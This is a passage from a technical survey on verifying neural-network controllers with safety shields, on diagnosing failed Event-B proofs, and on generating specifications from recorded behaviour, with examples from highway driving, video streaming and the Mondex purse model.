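|x| ≤ 8  ⊢  some u from −1 to 1 satisfies |1.2x + u| ≤ 8
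```

It contains no network weights, only the position, the action and their limits. HREMO would still need a way to find the number 5. HREMO also adds only invariants, but here the guard has to change as well. With |x| ≤ 5 as a new invariant, preservation fails because the old guard still lets the vehicle move out to 8.

Automatic repair can make guards too strict, as in Event-B Agent's sorting program, where added guards left the algorithm stuck. The availability condition rules out a guard that permits nothing, but a guard that always permits only a full push towards the centre satisfies both conditions and makes the vehicle zigzag.

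### A highway driver with a shield in B

*Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* (Vu, 2025) describes a shield that Vu built in B, Event-B's predecessor, with Jannik Dunkelau and Michael Leuschel. The controller is a neural network trained to drive on a simulated three-lane highway. It chooses once a second whether to speed up, slow down, carry on, or change lane to the left or right.

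The B model has one operation, B's counterpart of an event, for each of these actions. ProB reads the current positions and speeds and gives the network a list of the actions whose guards are true. The network then takes the action on the list that it scores highest.

The guards in the original version use fixed distances. Speeding up requires at least 40 metres to the car in front, and carrying on requires 30. The shield blocks slowing down only if the car in front is closer than 10 metres and a lane change is permitted, so some action is always available.

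Vu and his co-authors tested the shield in simulation and did not try to prove preservation. They ran 1,000 drives of up to a minute for each setting. With the shield, the share of drives without a crash rose from 45.4 to 91.8 per cent for one network, and from 78.5 to 97.4 per cent for another trained with a larger penalty for crashing. Their model could not have supported a proof that the car never crashes, because it constrains little beyond the car's own speed and acceleration. After the operation for speeding up, it allows every car to be anywhere and the variable Crash to be either true or false.

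Almost all the remaining crashes that Vu examined had the same cause. The controller selected the slow-down action when the car was already at its minimum speed of 20 metres per second, so the action had no effect, and the car in front was moving more slowly. The shield had permitted an action that led from a safe state to an unsafe one. If the model had included the minimum speed, the preservation proof would have failed and exposed this case without simulation.

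Leuschel then replaced the fixed distances with a formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of rules for self-driving cars:

```
distance = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / (2b)  −  w² / (2c)
```

Here v is the rear car's speed, t its reaction time, a its greatest acceleration and b its braking. The front car has speed w and strongest braking c. The formula allows for the rear car accelerating until it reacts and then braking, while the front car brakes as hard as it can. A negative result counts as zero. With a reaction time of one second and all the limits at 5 m/s², two cars at 20 metres per second need 45 metres between them, and at 30 they need 65.

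Vu also retrained the networks with a lower minimum speed and added an adversarial one, which earned rewards for collisions. These are the percentages of drives without a crash:

| Network | No shield | Fixed distances | RSS distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Larger crash penalty | 98.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 23.9 | 98.7 |

The shields differ little in the top two rows because the retrained networks seldom did anything dangerous. The bottom row is the relevant test, since a shield's proof has to cover the worst possible network. The fixed distances failed badly there. Leuschel's version still has no complete proof. When other cars surround the vehicle, there may be no action that guarantees the required distance.

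### The ABZ 2025 case study

This work inspired the 2025 case study of ABZ, a conference on formal methods, including B and Event-B. The task was to develop a safety controller for highway driving, using the same simulator. The proceedings, *Rigorous State-Based Methods* (2025), contain five case-study papers. A brief literature search found no B or Event-B solution among them, although Vu notes that other researchers had already translated an extended version of RSS into Event-B.

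Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, give a full proof for a single lane with one other car. KeYmaera X is a prover for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. The requirement is that the cars stay at least one car length apart, measured between their positions. It is not inductive, because a fast car close behind a slow one satisfies it and then crashes. For a car driving behind another, the core of their invariant compares where the two would stop:

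```
x + v²/(2b) + L  <  y + w²/(2c)
```

The rear car is at x, the front car is at y, and L is the length of a car. The value b is the weakest braking that the rear car can rely on, and c is the strongest braking of the front car. If the rear car drives at 30 m/s, the front car at 20 m/s, and both brake at 5 m/s², the rear car needs 90 metres to stop and the front car needs 40, so the clear gap must exceed 50 metres.

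Their shield permits an acceleration only if the car could still stop in time after waiting for its next decision. Otherwise the car brakes, which is always possible and preserves the invariant. KeYmaera X proved that the car never hits the one in front, however long the trip, and the main proof took about 15 seconds. Prebet and colleagues then used refinement, much as an Event-B engineer would, to carry the result over to a network that chooses among braking, idling and accelerating.

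In a simulated test of one network, the car in front made emergency stops and the network's car had weaker brakes than in training. Without a shield, the network's car crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. With the shield, and starting from states inside the invariant, it never crashed.

The shield's formula can also serve as a specification for the network itself. A second network had driven 1,000 test runs without a crash. In 1.9 hours, a verifier checked this network's choices against the formula and found 11,059 input regions where the network violated it. Simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic.

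In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues describe a shield that overrides the network with a few rules, such as slowing down when the gap is below the RSS distance. They used a model checker to confirm that the shield always follows these rules, but they did not prove that following them prevents collisions. They tested that in simulation, which produced 210 crashes in 400 runs without the shield and one in 800 runs with it.

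Their results also show that a shield can sharply reduce how far a car travels. Their most cautious version assumed that the car in front might be standing still. Without a shield, one single-lane network covered an average of 970 metres in 100 seconds and did not crash in any of its 50 runs. With the cautious shield, it covered 80 metres. The shield slowed the car until nothing was in view ahead, then stopped intervening, and the network itself brought the car to a halt. Bombarda and colleagues raised the distance to 1,440 metres with a version that also makes the car speed up when there is room, but that version changed 40 per cent of the network's decisions.

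In *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) run a model checker during the drive. The network ranks its actions, and the checker picks the highest-ranked one that is guaranteed to keep the time to collision at two seconds or more until the next check. They argue that looking this far ahead is sufficient, but the lane example suggests it is not, because a vehicle can pass each check and still arrive at 7.88 with no permitted action left. The shield prevented collisions in their experiments, but only an invariant would show that a safe action will always be available.

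### Checking a neural certificate while the system runs

The proved highway shield depends on an invariant that people worked out. For other systems, the only candidate invariant may be a neural barrier certificate too large to verify over all states. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, verify such a certificate only in the region the system is about to enter.

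Their monitor does not need access to the controller, only limits on its actions. At each observation it does the following:

1. It computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a chosen time.
2. If the region contains no unsafe state, it stops there.
3. Otherwise it finds a place where the certificate is zero, between the current state and the unsafe one. It checks the certificate's conditions there and in the neighbouring parts of the region, one linear piece of the network at a time.
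4. If a condition fails, it gives a warning, which can trigger a backup controller.

Each check has to finish before the next observation, and its result has to stay valid until the following check is complete. The region therefore extends two observation intervals beyond the time the backup needs.

Henzinger and colleagues tried this on a simulated satellite approaching another, a system with six variables and a decision every 0.1 seconds. For a certificate with eight layers of 16 units, an ordinary verifier had returned no result after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average. It found violations in 5 of 323 runs when looking four seconds ahead, and in 164 when looking 20 seconds ahead. A warning means the certificate fails somewhere the satellite might go, so some of those runs may have been safe.

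The method gives up the proof about states not yet visited. Before launch, nobody knows whether the certificate will hold along the route, and a run without warnings does not show whether it will hold on the next one. The method also does not prove availability. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the backup may act too late if the system is already close to leaving the certified region.

### When the model or the sensors are wrong

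A proved shield covers every state in J in advance, but only for the system in the model. Prebet and colleagues found that the case study's written description and its simulator define braking differently. In the description, braking slows the car, but in the simulator's default setting it lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 therefore gets a new target of 15 and accelerates. The B and Asmeta shields both treat braking as the safe choice.

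Prebet and colleagues used a type of shield that normally intervenes only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts. The simulator departed from the model so often that this condition would have switched the shield off in most states, so they had to relax the condition. They also found up to 181 simulated crashes in which the car had braked as the proof requires. These crashes disappeared when the simulator used finer time steps, so the error was in the simulation rather than the proof.

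Bombarda and colleagues recorded one crash with their shield, caused by missing observations. The simulator reported only the four nearest vehicles ahead, and a car in the same lane entered the list too late. When decisions were made twice a second instead of once, the crash did not recur in 100 further runs. Betancourt and Castiglioni (2025) study this kind of weakness in *On The Road Again (Safely)* by disturbing a simulated highway and estimating statistically how safe a driving agent remains.

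The lane shield is just as vulnerable. With the 40 per cent growth that made the unshielded network fail, the strongest push can hold the vehicle only at positions up to 2.5, so a shield that allows positions up to 4 no longer protects it. If the equations are right but the sensor reads 2 when the vehicle is at 4, the shield will permit every action, including a full push outwards. That push would take the vehicle to 5.8, and it would eventually pass 8 even if every later reading were correct.

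## When a proof fails, which part is wrong?

HREMO treats every failed obligation as a sign that an invariant is missing. In Event-B, a proof can also fail because an existing invariant or an event is wrong, or because the prover is too weak to prove a true obligation. *How to Interpret Failed Proofs in Event-B* (Hoang, 2010) uses reachable states and inductive invariants to analyse the different ways to fix a model whose events fail to preserve an invariant.

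### One failed proof, four repairs

ProB's *Tutorial Model Checking, Proof and CBC* has a small B example whose invariant is that a counter never exceeds 128. The operation Double doubles the counter whenever it is below 100, and Halve halves it, rounding down. If the counter starts at 1, it only holds 0 or a power of two up to 128, so a model checker finds no violation. But the proof for Double fails, because 65 satisfies the invariant and doubling it gives 130.

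The tutorial matches each repair to a judgement about the failing step. For the step from 65 to 130, the repairs could look like this:

| Judgement | Repair | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| 65 should never occur | strengthen the invariant | the counter is 0 or a power of two |
| the step should not happen | strengthen the guard | double only up to 64 |
| the step should end elsewhere | change the action | cap the result at 128 |
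| 130 is acceptable | weaken the invariant | raise the limit to 198 |

Any one of these changes makes all the proofs succeed, and the failed obligation gives no reason to prefer one. An engineer modelling a volume control would probably cap the result, while one who knows the counter stores the size of a memory block would add the power-of-two invariant.

If a model checker reaches a violation by running the system from its initial state, strengthening the invariant can't help, because the system can actually reach the state before the violation.

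Sometimes the intention behind the model determines which part is wrong. Teaching slides from the IMDEA Software Institute (2022) model a search through a list for a value v that is known to be there. The position r starts at 1 and moves right while the entry at r is not v. The proof that r stays inside the list fails, because the invariants allow a state in which the only copy of v lies to the left of r. Nobody intended the search to skip v, so the repair is to add the invariant that v occurs at r or to its right.

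The prover is usually the easiest part to test. When the older provers in Atelier B, a tool for the B method, fail to prove a formula, the failure doesn't show whether there is a logical error, according to *Debugging Support in Atelier B* (2023). An SMT solver can also disprove a formula and return values that make it false, and the paper presents a tool that translates those values back into B. ProB's *Tutorial Disprover* describes a similar plug-in for Rodin. It searches for a counterexample to a single proof obligation, and if it covers every case without finding one, it counts the obligation as proved. It can't count an obligation as proved this way when the model doesn't fix the size of a set, such as the set of purses in Mondex, because ProB then checks only one size.

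The proof of a true obligation may also fail because the prover lacks a lemma. *Automating Event-B invariant proofs by rippling and proof patching* (Lin, Bundy and colleagues, 2019) combined a guided form of rewriting with a program that invents lemmas, and significantly increased the number of preservation proofs completed without a person. HREMO doesn't invent lemmas, so it looks for an invariant even when the proof needs a lemma.

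### The events missing from Mondex

In the tenth round on the sixth Mondex model, HREMO found nothing that would discharge either of the two remaining obligations. Both concerned an invariant that it had proposed itself:

```
idleT = currentT[idleTP]
```

In the fifth model, idleT is the set of transfers whose receiving side is idle. The sixth model replaces it with idleTP, the set of idle receiving purses, and currentT, which maps each purse to its current incoming transfer. The equation requires the idle transfers to be exactly the current transfers of the idle purses.

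The sixth model also has new events that close a transfer when one purse has aborted and the other is still idle. One of them removes a purse p2 from idleTP and deletes its entry in currentT. Without the hypotheses that play no part, its obligation is

```
idleT = currentT[idleTP]
p2 ∈ idleTP
p2 ↦ t ∈ currentT
⊢  idleT = ({p2} ⩤ currentT)[idleTP \ {p2}]
```

where {p2} ⩤ currentT is the function without its entry for p2. The event removes the transfer t from the right-hand side. It leaves idleT alone, because a new event has no abstract version that could change it. No extra invariant can rescue this proof, short of one implying that the event never happens.

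Llano Rodriguez describes both obligations as unprovable. But in the other one, as she prints it, p2 has aborted and the event leaves idleTP unchanged. If no purse can be both aborted and idle, deleting p2's entry does not affect the transfers of idle purses, and the goal holds. This failure may have come from an ordinary missing invariant, although the first did not.

She lists three explanations for a round that makes no progress. HR may be unable to form the invariant, the proof may need two invariants together, or the refinement may be wrong. HREMO cannot tell which explanation is correct. She inspected the models by hand and found that her fifth model did not cover every way a transfer can end after an abort. Adding the missing events removed the inconsistency.

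Butler and Yadav's published model never produces these failures, because its invariant is weaker:

```
currentT[idleTP] ⊆ idleT
```

An inclusion still holds after transfers are removed from its left side, so with the inclusion as the invariant, a closed transfer could stay in idleT indefinitely while every proof succeeded. Whether that is a mistake depends on what idleT is for. HREMO found the discrepancy only because it selects strong conjectures over weaker ones. If HR had proposed both the equation and the inclusion, the filter would have dropped the inclusion because it follows from the equation. This selection rule can make HREMO lose a true invariant, but here it exposed a modelling error.

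### Brakes and cruise control

Ireland's proof critics patched proofs. Ireland, Grov and Butler, in *Reasoned Modelling Critics*, extend them so that a failed proof can also lead to a suggested change in the model. Their example is a car whose brakes must be off while the cruise control is on:

```
cc = on  ⇒  brake = off
```

The event for pressing the brake pedal has the action brake := on. If the cruise control is on, the event breaks the invariant. Adding the guard cc = off makes the proof succeed, but it also stops the driver from braking while the cruise control is on. This is the same kind of over-restriction that ruined Event-B Agent's sorting program. The better repair adds the action cc := off, so that braking switches the cruise control off.

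The method ranks the two using priorities that the designer assigns to the variables. Here the brakes matter more than the cruise control. The critic suggests a new action if the variable that has to change matters less than those the event already updates, and a guard if it matters more. So pressing the pedal switches off the cruise control, but the cruise control can be switched on only when the brakes are off, because the software should not release them.

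Only the priorities, which the designer assigns, distinguish the safe repair from the dangerous one. If the priorities are equal, the repairs are not ranked. The published rules also depend on how the invariant is written, and the equivalent formula brake = on ⇒ cc = off does not trigger them. They do not check whether a new action breaks another invariant or whether a new guard causes a deadlock. The journal version, *Reasoned modelling critics* (2013), adds a prototype.

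Several failures together can be more informative than one. In the bridge model with traffic lights, proofs fail for two events. For one event, the analysis suggests that the mainland light must be red when the island light is green. For the other, it suggests that the island light must be red when the mainland light is green. Both conditions follow from the single statement that at least one light is always red, so the critic proposes that statement as an invariant instead of adding two guards. This invariant is one of the bridge's main safety requirements.

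### Patterns that come with their usual mistakes

Llano Rodriguez's refinement plans go further and compare the whole refinement step with a stored pattern. Each plan also lists common mistakes in using its pattern, with a critic for each. In the accumulator pattern, the abstract model does something in one step and the concrete model does it gradually. The pattern needs three events, one to start the process, one that repeats, and one that copies the result across. It also needs an invariant about the running total.

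In her worked example, the designer has tried to do it all with one event:

```
abstract event:   x := x + y
concrete event:   when n < y   then x := x + 1, n := n + 1

failed obligation:   n < y  ⊢  x + 1 = x + y
```

The goal is true only if y is 1. Searching for a missing invariant is pointless here, because any invariant that completed the proof would have to make y equal to 1 whenever the event can happen. The plan instead works through the mistakes in turn:

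1. It recognises a single step that someone has refined by counting, and suggests three events with a temporary total, x2, and a flag called start. The designer fills in the starting values x2 := x and n := 0.
2. The event that copies x2 to x now fails with the obligation start = TRUE ⊢ x2 = x + y. It has no guard to ensure that the counting has finished, so the plan suggests one. The correct guard is n = y.
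3. The proof still fails. Since the guard is now present, the plan suggests an invariant, in the form of a relation between x2, n, x and y that holds while start is true. HREMO can search for the relation, and x2 = x + n completes the proof.

A missing guard and a missing invariant cause the same kind of failure in the same event. The plan separates them by elimination, which works because the pattern specifies what the guard should look like. This doesn't work for a design that resembles no stored pattern, and Llano Rodriguez worked out plans for only four patterns. She also assumed that the abstract model was correct, so her plans would have missed the Mondex error, which was in the more abstract of the two models.

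### Letting the designer choose

The critics proved too syntactic to handle new situations, so Grov and colleagues turned to design space exploration. Their program would generate several alternative models and let the designer choose. In their bank example, one event starts a transfer and puts it on a pending list, another debits the source account, and a third credits the target. The model has two faults. It gets stuck if every account has started a transfer and none has enough money, and the sum of the balances drops between a debit and the matching credit.

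ProB marks each recorded state as good or bad, depending on whether it satisfies the invariants. HR then looks for what the bad states have in common. It conjectured that the debit event leads to bad states and that every bad state has an account with a transfer under way. The exploration produced four alternatives:

| Fault | Alternative | What it treats as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gets stuck | merge the start and debit events, so that a transfer begins only if the money is there | the level of detail |
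| gets stuck | add an event that cancels a transfer without funds | a missing case |
| total changes | count money in transit as well as balances | the invariant |
| total changes | add a more abstract model that moves the money in one step | the level of detail |

The generator combines small operations, such as deleting a variable or merging two events. For the first merger, it produced 12 models without guidance and two when restricted to the debit event and the pending list. People had to select the operations and read through HR's output. For the one-step transfer, HR found only that the total balances in the two models agree, but the refinement proof needs a relation for each account.

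### Lakatos and the hollow cube

Mathematicians also have to decide what to change when they find a counterexample. In *Proofs and Refutations*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos discusses Euler's conjecture that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, so V − E + F is 4.

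Monster-barring redefines "polyhedron" to exclude the hollow cube, so the cube is no longer a counterexample. Exception-barring keeps the cube as a counterexample and narrows the conjecture, for instance to polyhedra without cavities or to convex ones. Lemma incorporation makes the failed proof step a condition of the theorem. Cauchy's proof removes one face and stretches the rest flat, which is impossible with the hollow cube, so the theorem is restricted to polyhedra that can be flattened this way.

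An Event-B engineer who changes the counter's invariant to exclude 65 is doing something like monster-barring. But a mathematician can simply adopt a new definition, while the engineer has to prove that the initial state and every event respect the exclusion. Adding a guard is closer to exception-barring. The critics and HREMO are closest to lemma incorporation, because they start from the step that failed.

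Colton and Pease (2005), in *The TM system for repairing non-theorems*, built some of Lakatos's methods into a program, which they had presented at the 2004 Workshop on Disproving. TM first uses OTTER to try to prove a conjecture, then its negation. If both attempts fail, MACE generates examples that satisfy the conjecture and others that violate it. HR forms concepts to classify these examples, and TM looks for a concept that covers only examples that satisfy the conjecture. TM then adds this concept to the conjecture as a condition and uses OTTER to try to prove the modified conjecture.

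For the false conjecture that a times b equals b times a in every group, MACE found groups of each size up to 8 that satisfy the equation, and counterexamples of sizes 6 and 8. HR produced 37 special kinds of group, including those in which every element is its own inverse, and OTTER proved the conjecture for that kind. Colton and Pease tried TM on 98 false conjectures from a standard library, and it found meaningful modifications for 81. Monroy, Bundy and Ireland had already looked for added conditions that turn a false conjecture into a theorem, in *Proof Plans for the Correction of False Conjectures* (1994).

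TM's repairs are correct theorems, but they may not be what the user wanted. The same method could turn the false claim that the lane vehicle never passes 8 into the true claim that it never passes 8 if it starts within 5. The new claim is useful, but it doesn't cover a vehicle that starts at 6. TM also modifies true conjectures that OTTER cannot prove in the time allowed, so it can add an unnecessary condition when the prover is weak.

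### More suspects when the controller is a neural network

A proof about a learned controller can fail for reasons that did not arise in the bridge model. The network may choose a bad action, or the vehicle equations or camera assumptions may be wrong. The counterexample may be unreachable, or the solver may have run out of time or reported a false alarm. Each cause has a test that can distinguish it from the others.

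| Suspect | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| solver | calculate one exact step from the reported state; if there is no state, split the region or allow more time | the step is harmless, or a proof appears |
| unreachable state | search backwards from it, or try to prove an invariant that excludes it | no run from a starting state leads there |
| vehicle model | repeat the action on a test track and measure the next position | the measurement differs from the prediction |
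| perception | give the controller the true position instead of the camera's reading | the failure disappears |
| network | calculate whether another possible action would preserve the invariant | another action would, and the network did not choose it |

The lane controller's first candidate invariant, |x| ≤ 8, failed on the step from 8 to 8.6. The arithmetic is right, so the solver is not at fault. The network already steers back with full force at 8, so retraining it would not have helped. The candidate is wrong because it includes unreachable states. The vehicle starts within 3 of the centre and never gets as far as 8.

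Suppose instead that the verifier predicts a step from 4 to 3.8, but on the track the vehicle moves to 4.6. This could happen because the vehicle drifts by 40 per cent per step instead of 20, or because the steering delivers only a fifth of its expected force. Repeating the test with the steering off shows which is wrong, since the vehicle moves to 5.6 if the cause is drift and 4.8 if it is steering. The error may also be in perception. If the camera reports −1 when the vehicle is at 4, the controller steers outwards and the vehicle moves to 5.3, whereas with the true reading it moves to 3.8, as predicted.

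Replaying the counterexample in simulation is cheaper than testing on a track, but it may be a weaker test than it seems. A simulator built from the verifier's own equations will reproduce any mistake in them, so agreement between the two rules out only an error in the solver. An independent simulator can also have faults, as Prebet and colleagues found in their highway tests. A state may also be reachable even if a thousand random runs never reach it.

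For ordinary programs, some of this work is already automatic. Huang and Meyer built Proof2Test, which turns the counterexample from a failed proof into a test the programmer can run. *What can be learned from failed proofs of non-theorems?* suggests tracing the failed branch of a proof back to the code responsible, which can locate an error more precisely than a counterexample. It is unclear what this would mean for a network. A failed branch might identify a range of inputs and a pattern of active units, but no single weight corresponds to a faulty line of code.

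### When the requirement is a suspect too

None of the tests in the table checks whether the requirement itself is right. Suppose a lane vehicle has to stay within 4 of the centre, and it swerves to 4.5 to avoid a cyclist. The swerve also occurs in the replay, the equations and the camera are accurate, and another action would have kept the vehicle within 4. According to the table, the network is at fault, but most people would say the requirement lacks an exception for cyclists.

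A failed proof shows that the requirement, the network and the model of the world cannot all be right together, but more testing of the vehicle won't settle which of them to give up. Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment in physics likewise tests a group of hypotheses, never one alone. Measurements can rule out errors in the equations and the camera, because how far the vehicle drifts is a matter of fact, but they can't establish what the vehicle *ought* to do near a cyclist.

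In some cases, a program can still show by calculation that the network is not at fault, even if nobody is sure about the requirement. If the vehicle really does start at 6, no action within the steering limit keeps it within 8 indefinitely, so no network could meet the requirement. The fault must then lie in the requirement, the starting conditions or the steering hardware, and choosing among these requires deciding what the vehicle is for.

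One could try to automate that decision too, by giving the program priorities, as in the cruise-control example, or recorded drives that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. This would help, since judging a particular swerve is easier than writing a general rule for swerving. But the labels then act as a second specification, which can also be incomplete. If they conflict with the written requirement, the program still has no basis for deciding which to correct.

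So a program can identify the faulty part only relative to what the engineers agree to hold fixed. If the requirement is in doubt, the program can reasonably run the physical tests, rule out the suspected parts that pass, and list the remaining repairs with the consequences of each. The wording of that list matters a good deal, because a designer could easily accept the guard cc = off in a long list of suggestions but would hardly accept the same guard written as "the driver cannot brake while the cruise control is on".

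## Can the search find a requirement that nobody wrote down?

A search through recorded runs can show what a controller does, and a proof can establish that the controller always does it. But a program given only the controller has no information about whether the controller should behave that way.

Suppose a car's speed v is a whole number of metres per second, starting at 15, and training has left its controller with these two habits:

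```
pedestrian ahead and v > 10       →  v := v − 1
no pedestrian ahead and v < 15    →  v := v + 1
```

In every other case the speed stays the same. The statement v ≥ 10 is an inductive invariant, because the speed falls only when it is above 10. It describes the car correctly, but it also means that the car never stops for anyone and drives over every crossing at 36 kilometres per hour or more. An engineer who adopted it as a requirement would have to reject any improved controller that stops.

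The engineer needs the car to stop when someone is on the crossing, but this controller doesn't meet that requirement. HR would never propose it because the recordings contradict it. Reporting near-conjectures wouldn't help either, since the car never stops for someone on the crossing. A search limited to true statements about a controller can't find the requirements that the controller breaks, which are the ones most worth finding.

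This was less of a problem in Event-B. Someone wrote the guards a = 0 and c = 0 on the bridge to keep the traffic one-way, so the one-way rule, which HREMO missed, is very likely a requirement as well as a fact about the model. A learned controller's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules someone wrote, so a regularity in it is much weaker evidence of what anyone wanted.

### Starting from hazards

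The missing information could come from what engineers know about accidents. Ireland, Llano and Colton (2018), in *The Use of Automated Theory Formation in Support of Hazard Analysis*, used HR to explore a model written in Promela, the input language of the model checker SPIN. They guided HR with knowledge about the model that is relevant to hazard analysis, instead of with failed proofs. The seven-page paper reports one experiment on one model. Ireland and colleagues argue that such knowledge will make it possible to explore how safety properties could be violated, but the abstract doesn't mention any hazard that HR uncovered.

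The bridge illustrates what hazard knowledge might add. If an engineer marks cars meeting head-on as a hazard, the variables a and c become the prioritised concepts even though no proof has failed. HR's conjecture that no state has cars heading in both directions would then go to the top of the list instead of failing the proof test. The engineer still has to know that head-on meetings are bad. The program would express this in the model's variables and, if the model allows a meeting, look for what the states leading to it have in common.

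Engineers also have systematic ways of listing hazards. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they look for control actions that would be dangerous in some situation. In *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, Thomas splits such an action into four parts: the controller, whether it gives or withholds a command, the command itself, and the context. In his example, a train's controller gives the command to open the doors while the train is moving.

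Once the parts are separate, a program can list their combinations for an engineer to judge. Three yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform and whether there is an emergency, make eight contexts. The controller can give or withhold the command in each, which makes 16 cases. One of them is a stationary train with a fire on board and its doors shut. If nobody had thought of that case, the engineer's judgment would supply a requirement that nobody had written down. But the program can only combine conditions that someone chose to include, and 20 conditions would produce over two million cases.

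### Labelled runs

People can also supply the judgement by labelling examples. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) defines specification mining as finding properties that either unify a set of observations or separate positive examples from negative ones. Unifying the observations only describes them, whereas separating good runs from bad ones relies on someone having decided which were bad. If people label as bad the drives in which the car passed a pedestrian at 10 metres per second, a learner can search for a rule that excludes those drives, such as one about stopping.

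*Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) presents GR1MINE, a tool that learns formulas from runs labelled in this way. The formulas are in GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic, which describes what must happen always or repeatedly. Existing tools can build a controller directly from a GR(1) formula. GR1MINE found a formula for each of the 60 specifications in its benchmark. An earlier tool, which looked for the shortest formula that separated the same runs, produced formulas that were either trivial or unrealizable (no controller could satisfy them). So a formula's agreement with the labels is weak evidence that it is the right requirement, much as agreement with a short trace was weak evidence for an invariant.

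Recordings can also be wrong about what happened. If a camera misses the pedestrian, for example, a bad drive looks like an ordinary one. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) argues that learners should allow for errors in the content of a run as well as in its label.

### Trusted algorithms as a source of requirements

Neural networks often replace programs that people have used for years. In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) use those programs, which they call references, as a guide to correct behaviour. Their tool, SpecTRA, needs only recordings of a reference's behaviour and never reads its code.

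Their main example is Pensieve, a network that chooses the quality of the next few seconds of a streamed video from six bitrates between 300 and 4,300 kilobits per second. If the rate is too high, the video stops while the player waits for data. The two references are a buffer-based algorithm, which looks at how much video the player has in store, and a predictive one. SpecTRA works as follows:

1. It divides the possible inputs, here the seconds of stored video and the last three download times, into equal boxes.
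2. It keeps the boxes in which it has enough recordings of every reference.
3. For each box it pools the bitrates that the references chose. If the pool contains all six, the box says nothing about good behaviour and SpecTRA drops it.
4. It groups neighbouring boxes with similar pools and draws the smallest box around each group. The specification is that any input inside that box must lead to a bitrate in the pool.

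This took under 30 seconds and produced 30 specifications. One allows only the two lowest bitrates when the player has four to five seconds of stored video and recent downloads have been slow. That matches common sense, since the picture is about to freeze.

Chaudhary and colleagues also applied the method to congestion control, where the network Aurora decides how fast to send data. Using recordings set aside for testing, they measured how many inputs the specifications cover and how often the recorded choices for those inputs comply.

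| Recorded behaviour | Inputs covered | Compliance where covered |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based algorithm (reference) | 96% | 100% |
| Predictive algorithm (reference) | 59% | 87% |
| Pensieve, three sizes | 13–26% | 97–99% |
| BBR congestion control (reference) | 74% | 81% |
| Cubic congestion control (reference) | 79% | 79% |
| Aurora, three versions | 96–100% | 100% |

Chaudhary and colleagues had to adapt earlier hand-written specifications for the comparison. These covered at most 7 per cent of the references' test inputs, and those from a 2023 verification competition covered none. The generated specifications are a large improvement by that measure.

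Oddly, the table shows the predictive algorithm breaking specifications derived from its own behaviour in 13 per cent of the covered cases. In congestion control, both references break the specification about a fifth of the time, while Aurora almost never does. But SpecTRA generated just one specification there, and it forbids only leaving the sending rate unchanged. Aurora leaves the rate unchanged only if its output, a real number, is exactly zero. This will seldom happen, so Aurora's low violation rate means very little.

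A verifier then ran 90 checks, testing each of the 30 video specifications on three sizes of Pensieve. It proved eight, refuted 70 and ran out of time on 12. In one refuted case, the player had about one segment of video left and the last download had been slow, yet the network chose the highest bitrate, while the buffer-based algorithm would have chosen the lowest. The verifier found what looks like a real fault without anyone having to write a rule against it. But the networks complied in at least 97 per cent of covered recordings, so many of the violations may depend on input combinations that seldom or never occur in practice.

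### When the references share an error

Pooling the references' choices protects against a mistake that only one of them makes. Suppose SpecTRA had recordings of two older driving programs and the only choice was whether to brake:

| Program A | Program B | Generated specification |
|---|---|---|
| brakes | brakes | must brake |
| brakes | carries on | none |
| carries on | carries on | must not brake |

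Suppose engineers tuned both programs on dry roads, so that both brake too late in the rain. The last row would then make their shared error a requirement, and a network that has correctly learned to brake earlier on wet roads would fail verification. Coverage and compliance would still look excellent, because they compare the specification with the same two programs. Finding the error requires evidence from outside them, such as a measured stopping distance on a wet road.

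Adding a third program that brakes in time would remove the false requirement, but it would also remove a true one wherever that program made a mistake. Chaudhary and colleagues used only two references per application because they expected more to leave fewer useful regions. They describe the specifications as guidance, not strict requirements, partly because a network is supposed to outperform the programs it replaces. For anything safety-critical, I would go further and treat a violation as a reason to examine the case, and compliance as hardly any evidence of safety.

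### Specifications from data

Many networks have no trusted predecessor. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) generates specifications from labelled data instead. It trains a decision tree on inputs and their correct outputs, and each path through the tree ends in a box of inputs. The specification for each box is its most common label in a classification task, or the range within one standard deviation of its average output in a numerical task.

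They compared the result with rules people had written for predicting a mobile network's speed, such as the rule that a steadily rising speed will keep rising.

| Specifications | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| written by people | 89.6% | 38.9% | 54.2% |
| decision tree | 71.9% | 100.0% | 83.6% |
| fixed grid of boxes | 77.6% | 99.5% | 87.2% |

Precision is the share of covered examples that comply. Recall falls when specifications leave examples uncovered, and F1 combines the two. The decision tree has a higher F1 than the human rules, but precision matters more for a requirement. Here the correct answer violated a generated specification in 28 per cent of the covered cases. The choice of range may explain much of this, since about a third of a bell-shaped distribution lies more than one standard deviation from its average. Precision was 99.96 per cent on an intrusion-detection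 task and 43 per cent on a radio task with 4,096 inputs.

Jin and colleagues also attach a statistical guarantee to each specification. With 50,000 examples, its true accuracy is at most 0.55 percentage points below the measured accuracy, with 95 per cent confidence. But every example outside the box counts as a success. A specification that covered 100 of the 50,000 examples and was wrong about all of them would score 99.8 per cent.

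The method suits prediction, where the data contain the right answer, but driving records contain only what drivers did. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or biased data can produce false specifications. For example, a record of drivers who never stop at crossings would produce v ≥ 10 again.

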